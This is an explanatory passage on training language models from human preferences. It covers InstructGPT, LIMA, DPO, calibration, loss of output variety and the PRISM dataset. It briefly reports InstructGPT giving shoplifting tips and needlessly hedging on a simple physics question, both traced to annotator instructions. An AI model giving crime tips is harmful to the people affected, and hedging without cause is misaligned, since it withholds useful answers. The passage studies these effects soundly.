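Annotators preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 of the same size, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

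InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons against a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations. This is a fairer test of imitation than the Reddit summary experiment, since the same team of annotators wrote the demonstrations and ranked the replies. As in that experiment, though, the preference-trained model had also learned from demonstrations.

A larger set of labels for other tasks was less useful. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of existing language tasks, FLAN and T0. Annotators liked both models less than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The collections favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and answering factual questions. These two uses made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up 57%.

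Ouyang and colleagues also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. An automatic grader rated 25% of answers from the largest GPT-3 as both true and informative, compared with 27% from a model trained on demonstrations alone and 69% from InstructGPT. On tasks that required the model to use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

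InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better, and when told to be offensive it was much worse. It also did no better on tests of social bias. During training, annotators had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. When asked how to steal from a grocery shop, GPT-3 wrote more questions, while InstructGPT gave tips.

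The instructions given to annotators probably had other effects too. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT began by saying that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told annotators to reward humility.

### Keeping what pretraining taught

Training against the reward model lowered scores on several standard tests. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag asks which continuation of a passage is most plausible. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with sample questions in the prompt:

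| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text. They added this term to the quantity that training tries to maximise:

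γ · E[log π(x)]

where x is now a piece of pretraining text and γ sets how much the term counts. The policy saw eight such texts for every reply it wrote. This removed most of the losses, and annotators liked the replies about as much as before. But the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP and translation, and on SQuAD when the prompt contained no sample questions.

Strengthening the KL penalty didn't work as well. In tests with the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength failed to restore the scores, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts rarely require.

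### What 73% agreement means

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). To see what this implies about their accuracy, suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each annotator finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.726 gives a = (1 + √0.452)/2, so each annotator would be right about 84% of the time.

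However, annotators could agree at the same rate without making any mistakes. Suppose some comparisons are matters of taste, on which people divide evenly, and everyone agrees on the rest. Two annotators would agree on half of the matters of taste by chance. If matters of taste made up 55% of comparisons, overall agreement would again be about 73%.

Whether annotators disagree because of mistakes or differences of taste affects how accurate a reward model can be. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy, or 69.6% for annotators whose choices were not in the training data. If disagreements are mistakes, a perfect reward model would match 84% of choices, well above what these models achieved. If they are differences of taste, a model that gives everyone the same answer could match at most about 73%, which these models had almost reached. Most comparisons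 had only one annotator, to save money, so the training data aren't enough to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Suppose that on a fifth of the comparisons, every annotator prefers a polished but wrong reply. They would agree on all of these, so an overall agreement rate of 72.6% would mean they agreed on only 66% of the rest. They would then be right on 78% of the rest and 62% of all comparisons, rather than the 84% implied by independent errors.

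The annotators probably shared some errors, because they worked from the same written instructions and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers had also selected people partly for agreeing with them. But selection is probably not the main cause of the agreement, since the new annotators took no screening test and agreed with each other even more often, 77.3% of the time.

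Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when annotators stand in for a system's designers or report facts, but not when they represent a population with differing views. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that people's preferences drift over time, so even one person's answers may change.

### A thousand demonstrations

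If tuning mostly selects among things a model can already do, a small number of good examples should be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people. They tested it by fine-tuning LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the demonstrations from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves, in a consistent style.

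Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, and 43% against GPT-4. These models had different pretraining from LIMA, so the results can't isolate the effect of tuning. The workers also preferred LIMA's replies to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, which is a cleaner comparison because both models had the same pretraining.

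LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues retrained it with 30 sample conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model from scratch how to hold a conversation, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

In further tests with a smaller model, using sixteen times as many examples did not improve the results, while filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. A language model rated the responses for helpfulness and did not check whether their answers were correct. Many of the prompts asked for things like recipes and advice, where good formatting helps a lot.

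### Does tuning add anything new?

Tasks with checkable answers are a harder test of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task, school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific examples worked much better. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that style stops improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more.

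A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the model already had the ability but it was hard to bring out. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes part of the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It instead measures how long a program must be to get a given performance from a model. In the models it examined, tuning made the same strong performance available with much shorter programs. On this measure, tuning makes existing abilities easier to use, which can be a large practical change.

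Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, so it doesn't directly concern human preferences. Researchers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that tuned models did better with few attempts, but the pretrained models often caught up when given many.

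*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning but right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But in a longer training run, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when correct answers counted regardless of format, which suggests a modest improvement in reasoning itself.

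A high pass@64 is not conclusive, because a model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning or luck. There is still good reason to expect limits. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains, if all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and claims that no tuning can bring out an ability that pretraining didn't provide.

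That claim seems too strong. Fine-tuning on demonstrations does not depend on the model's own successes, since the loss raises the probability of the written reply however unlikely it was before. With enough demonstrations, fine-tuning becomes hard to distinguish from more pretraining. Reinforcement learning can also build on partial abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it improves simple steps a model can sometimes perform and combines them into solutions the model could not reach before. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, independently, it solves the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem in 60% of attempts. Whether this is a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

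### Confidence after tuning

Tuning can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.8. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 0.96, it was correct 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was correct only 55% of the time at the same probability.

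OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after RLHF. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, and RLHF made its calibration worse, according to Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*. However, OpenAI's *GPT-4* reports that the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but much better after RLHF.

The training objectives may explain this. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns exactly those probabilities. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for each right answer, it averages 0.58 by choosing A 70% of the time and 0.7 by always choosing A. A KL penalty weakens the incentive to always choose A but may not remove it. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives A a probability of 0.7, the best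 policy still chooses A 99% of the time.

Later experiments fit this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and the one fine-tuned on demonstrations, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the version also trained on comparisons by direct preference optimisation. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that direct preference optimisation gave the worst calibration of the methods compared, and reduced the calibration error with further fine-tuning designed for that purpose.

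Developers can also correct the confidence scores afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model to adjust the confidence of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. Such a correction makes the scores more accurate but doesn't change the answers, so users still need to see the scores to know when to doubt an answer.

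## Direct preference optimisation: preference tuning as supervised learning

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which fits a policy directly to recorded comparisons using the kind of loss that trains a classifier. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model or generate any replies during training. It works because the RLHF objective has an exact solution.

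### The best policy has a formula

For a customer's message x, RLHF looks for the policy π that makes E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) as large as possible. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reply's score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies, and dividing each product by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

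To check that no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective gives

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The objective is therefore largest at π*.

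The two drafts from the shop have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and each has a reference probability of 0.5. If β is 1, the best policy produces draft A 69% of the time, which is also the probability that an annotator chooses it under the Bradley–Terry model. If β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A are e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1, so the best policy almost never produces B, although an annotator would still prefer B in 31% of comparisons.

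Developers can't use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every reply the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens. RLHF instead approaches the best policy gradually, by sampling replies and adjusting their probabilities.

### Removing the impossible sum

Rafailov and colleagues started from the second formula, which gives the reward in terms of the policy. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same message. Since β log Z(x) is the same for both replies, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a loss that contains no reward model and no Z(x):

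loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β times a log-ratio in place of each score. A language model can easily compute the probability of a given reply, so evaluating the loss doesn't require generating new replies.

Replacing the score in this way loses nothing in theory. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a log-ratio can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, except for shifts that add the same amount to the score of every reply to a message. These shifts change neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

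Suppose β is 0.1 and training has begun. The chosen reply has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as likely under the model being trained as under the reference model. The rejected reply has a log-ratio of −1, so it is 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1), or 0.3, which gives a predicted probability of 0.574 that the annotator prefers the chosen reply. The loss is −log 0.574, or 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

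Gradient descent now raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of 0.1 × (1 − 0.574), or 0.043. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.057, so the policy learns more from pairs it ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

### How a preferred reply can become less likely

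The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, although in the first case both replies are less likely than before training. The probability they lose must go to other replies, which the annotator may never have seen.

Suppose the shop's model can also write a draft C, which denies that the customer paid twice. The annotator compared only A and B and preferred A. With β at 0.1, two very different policies have the same loss:

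| | Draft A (chosen) | Draft B (rejected) | Draft C (never compared) | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.44 |
| Second policy | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.775 | 0.531 | 1.38 |

RLHF would treat these policies differently. It computes the KL penalty on replies that the policy itself generates, so the second policy would receive a larger penalty for generating C three quarters of the time. The reward model would also score C, although perhaps not reliably.

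A fall in the preferred reply's probability is sometimes appropriate. If both drafts get the refund policy wrong, the exact RLHF solution may also lower the probability of both in favour of better replies. But a comparison doesn't record whether the preferred reply was good, so DPO can't distinguish this case from the one in the table. One possible remedy is to add the ordinary demonstration loss for the preferred reply. For draft A, this added loss would be 0.13 under the first policy and 1.51 under the second.

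### Early results

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that was standard in RLHF. In one test, a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the comparisons and the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. The two methods have the same objective, so PPO must have been worse at optimising it.

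They also trained a 6-billion-parameter model on the 2020 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries were preferred to the posters' own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

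Another model in the test was trained only to imitate the summaries that annotators had chosen, and it did not improve significantly on the model it started from. DPO used the same chosen summaries but also the rejected ones, so most of its gain seems to have come from the contrast between the two.

The results apply to small models, and PPO's performance depends heavily on its settings. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't get it to beat the untuned model, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling. DPO performed about as well and used far less computation when answering users.

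### Is this supervised learning?

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that DPO achieves alignment "in a supervised learning-like fashion". The training data are a fixed set of labelled pairs, and the loss is that of logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The model doesn't generate responses or receive rewards during training. Since RLHF has the same ideal solution as DPO, one could argue that reinforcement learning is only another way of solving a supervised problem.

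One objection to treating preference tuning as supervised learning is that the label describes a relation between two outputs. Draft A is "preferred" only in relation to draft B and might lose to a third draft, whereas a photograph of a husky is one regardless of what other photographs are in the dataset. The preference label therefore doesn't specify what the model should write.

A comparison also identifies something to avoid. This distinguishes it from a demonstration more than from a category label, since labelling a message "billing" already implies that "returns" is wrong. But a negative example teaches the model something only if somebody has judged it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that treats a person's demonstration as the winner and the model's own reply as the loser. With a simplified loss, the average correction is exactly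 that of supervised fine-tuning, because the effect of pushing down the model's own replies in proportion to how often it writes them averages to zero.

A more important difference is that the best policy need not resemble anything an annotator wrote or match how often annotators choose each reply. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model that imitates human text can be expected to repeat it half the time, but its developers want it never to do so. Similarly, with β at 0.1, the shop's best policy writes draft A more than 99.9% of the time, although only 69% of annotators would choose it. The developers fit a classifier to the annotators' choices so that they can use it to write text, rather than to predict those choices.

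DPO's procedure is therefore supervised learning, with the annotator's choice as an ordinary label. It is not imitation learning, and its success is judged by how good the model's replies are rather than how well it predicts labels. Much of the dispute arises because people use "supervised learning" to describe both the procedure and the aim.

### Why learning from the model's own replies can still help

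Swamy and colleagues prove that if reward models and policies can represent exactly the same preferences and training always finds the optimum, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, however many comparisons there are. Under these conditions, training a separate reward model gains nothing. A reward model also can't supply new human judgements, because it learns everything about preferences from the same comparisons. Yet they cite several earlier studies in which training on the language model's own outputs worked better than training on fixed comparisons.

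To find out why, they used the DPO loss to train two groups of models to summarise Reddit posts. The first group learned from the original human comparisons. For the second, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, ranked them. The best and worst summaries became a new training pair. Both groups started from the same model and took the same number of training steps, so they differed only in their data.

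With GPT-4o as the judge, the models that learned from their own summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues used only part of the human data. Policies that had already learned from the fixed comparisons also improved when trained on their own summaries, without further human feedback.

Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations. Using nearly three times as many prompts barely changed the result, which suggests that the extra summaries didn't help simply by making the problem easier for the optimiser. The gain remained when all the comparisons came from a single model, so varied training data for the reward model didn't seem to be the reason either. Both conditions used the same KL penalty, so that could not explain the gap.

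The separate reward model predicted held-out choices more accurately than the scores implied by a DPO policy, and was better at picking good summaries from a set. But the reward model and the policy had started from the same model and been trained on the same comparisons, so these results did not explain why the reward model did better.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for judging summaries is often simpler than a rule for writing them. Similarly, a path through a maze is correct if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples may be enough to show this. A policy has to give the right turn at every point, which takes many more examples to learn from comparisons. RLHF can first learn the simple rule for judging and then use computation to work out the behaviour that follows from it, whereas DPO has to learn the behaviour directly from the comparisons.

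If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the models wrote summaries of only two words, and learning from their own summaries gained at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was a version of ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference. Computing that score requires the reference, which a model could then output as its summary. Learning from the model's own summaries gave no improvement on this task.

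Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method. But in the ROUGE test, another pass through the fixed data raised the score slightly, so the models still had room to improve. The experiments used one family of models and one kind of task, mostly with GPT-4o as the judge. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation survived more tests than the others.

### Fixed data and forgetting

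Models also forget less when they learn from their own outputs, whether or not the training penalises bad ones. To test this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on chemistry questions in four ways:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |
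| The model's own outputs | Reinforcement learning that ignores failures | Reinforcement learning that also penalises failures |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. In this experiment, it compared correct answers with another model's incorrect ones. The trained model forgot earlier abilities about as badly as it did with supervised fine-tuning. The rewards came from checking answers, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about human preferences, but it does show that a loss comparing two outputs doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

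Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language models. It explained 96% in a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes and then had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer when the network was shown an even one, so the task had many equally correct solutions.

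This freedom let the researchers construct fixed labels as close as possible to the network's existing answers. Supervised learning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fixed data therefore do harm mainly when they are far from what the model would have produced. The InstructGPT results fit this account less well, because a much stronger KL penalty did not restore the lost test scores.

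For DPO, the result suggests using comparisons between replies written by the reference model, as the original recipe does. Developers often reuse public comparisons of other models' replies instead. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune the reference model on the chosen replies before applying DPO, which brings the model closer to the data.

### How a small bias reduces variety

Tuned models often give less varied answers than pretrained ones, which researchers call mode collapse. The RLHF objective doesn't require a loss of variety among answers with equal scores, because the best policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change.

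Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the annotators, who tend to prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and report finding it in preference datasets. The formula for the best policy shows how much damage such a bias could do. Suppose each reply's score is its quality plus α log π₀(y | x), so that a reply gains from being likely under the reference model. The best policy is then proportional to

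π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality/β)

Among equally good replies, tuning raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. For two equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078 and 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.010. After rescaling, the model produces the first joke 88% of the time and the second 12%.

The bias in this example raises the familiar joke's score by only 0.16 relative to the other joke's, so annotators would choose it in 54% of comparisons. Dividing by β turns this slight preference into a strong one. With β at 1, the split would be only 64 to 36.

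Any other small difference in score has the same effect, so a loss of variety doesn't prove that annotators prefer familiar text. If annotators had chosen the rarer joke 54% of the time, the same calculation would have made it the more common one. Typicality bias, a general preference for familiar text, is distinctive because it always favours replies that are already likely, and so reduces variety across many prompts.

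Other evidence points to the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, repeated answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. Users may want that consistency for factual questions, but it would be a problem for stories.

The variety of a model's output depends on the training data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers also released the intermediate stages of training, and found that the same sequence of methods produced different amounts of variety when the training data differed. Annotators' taste can't be the only cause of reduced variety either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM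 Fiction* reports that other researchers traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and people called Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data.

### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition across more than 70 models. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The researchers used another model to turn every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar these lists were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

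When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, while a smaller group of answers called it a weaver. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest that models may resemble each other because they share data sources or have learned from text that other models wrote. The study doesn't compare the models before and after preference tuning, so it can't show how much tuning contributed to the resemblance.

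The similarity scores are also hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues use answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

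Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and the rest used many less common images. Some answers offered several metaphors. In a set of answers from the original study, 90.2% included a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study gave people the same task, and many people would probably have written about a river too.

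Changing the prompt can recover some of the variety without further training. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and picking one at random according to the stated probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased variety, contrary to the claim that only changes in training would help.

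Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for many answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating answers, rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request scored 92.8% for coverage and the original verbalized-sampling prompt scored 77.6%. With a smaller model, the scores were 92.4% and 89.3%.

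## PRISM: preferences from people who differ

InstructGPT's data couldn't show whether its annotators disagreed because some made mistakes or because their tastes differed. Knowing who gave each answer would help, but most preference datasets don't record it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people born in 75 countries to a detailed profile of each person.

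Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave. Each then had about six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. They had no guidelines on what makes a good reply. Participants took 70 minutes on average, were paid £9 an hour and produced 8,011 conversations in total.

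Most participants in the survey agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average importance rating for each was between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should match their values. The average rating for that was 54, and answers were spread across the scale.

Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The British and American groups roughly matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but the whole sample did not represent the world's population. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), who present a later dataset in *PLURAL*, point out that over 65% of PRISM's participants were white and over 40% came from the US or UK.

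### Different raters, different winners

Some topics were more common in some groups. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people with different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People rated replies differently even when the question was the same, so differences in topic can't explain all the differences in ratings.

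Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often participants rated each one above the others. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans.

Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. Random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings, and the figures above are among the largest shifts for 21 models. Participants also gave lower ratings to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to replies with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", but the style features Kirk and colleagues measured explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

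To see how much the choice of raters matters, Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups from the American sample, took the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a poor model. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants made slightly better choices for the whole sample than representative groups did, but worse ones for participants who weren't white, a loss that average satisfaction alone would hide.

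No model suited most people. When the most popular model appeared with three others, American participants rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

### What annotators are for

Whether a representative sample is better than a carefully screened team depends on what the annotators are supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that their decision counts because they represent the people it affects, even if the designers disagree.

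| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers or with each other | A single verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Compare them with each other | Usually a single verdict |
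| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't require agreement with the designers or each other | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't require agreement with the designers or each other | By a rule that is fair, such as majority vote |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extending the designers' judgement. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened contractors partly for agreement with them.

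The AI company Anthropic took a different approach with an assistant it described in 2022. According to Coyne, its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. The researchers preferred people who had sophisticated and varied conversations with the model, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne classes this as evidence. However, the researchers also discussed hard cases with the crowdworkers in a chat channel, which made their judgements less independent.

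Jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues, is his example of authority. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would answer, and a developer then decides which groups make up the "jury" and in what proportions. To detect toxic comments, for instance, the developer could give more seats to the groups that such comments target. But the annotators' authority is limited if the developer can choose any jury.

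PRISM's census-matched samples and lack of guidelines make it useful for studying what a population thinks. But its participants had no authority, because no developer had agreed to follow their ratings. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard".

### How a 40% minority disappears

Even a perfectly representative sample doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect everyone's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one.

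Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the secular reply and 40% the religious one. A reward model that fits these votes exactly gives the secular reply a higher score, with a gap of

log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

If the reference model gives the two replies equal probabilities, the best policy under the RLHF objective favours the secular reply by odds of e^(0.405/β), which is the same as 1.5^(1/β). With β at 0.05, this is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The table shows how often the best policy would give the majority's preferred reply for different splits and values of β:

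| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |

The reward model correctly predicts that 40% of people would choose the religious reply, but this minority's preference disappears when the policy maximises the reward. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

Raising β to 1 would preserve the original proportions, including those of bad replies. If 5% of annotators carelessly chose a rude reply over a kind one, the model would be rude 5% of the time. The training objective cannot distinguish a minority with different values from a minority that made a mistake.

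### Why a third reply can change the winner

With more than two possible replies, a reward model doesn't always score the majority's favourite highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

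Suppose a third reply to the grieving person mentions both faith and friends, and 60% of the annotators rank the secular reply first, the mixed one second and the religious one last. The other 40% rank the mixed reply first, the religious one second and the secular one last.

| Reply | Share preferring it to the secular reply | Share preferring it to the mixed reply | Share preferring it to the religious reply | Average |
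|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Religious | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

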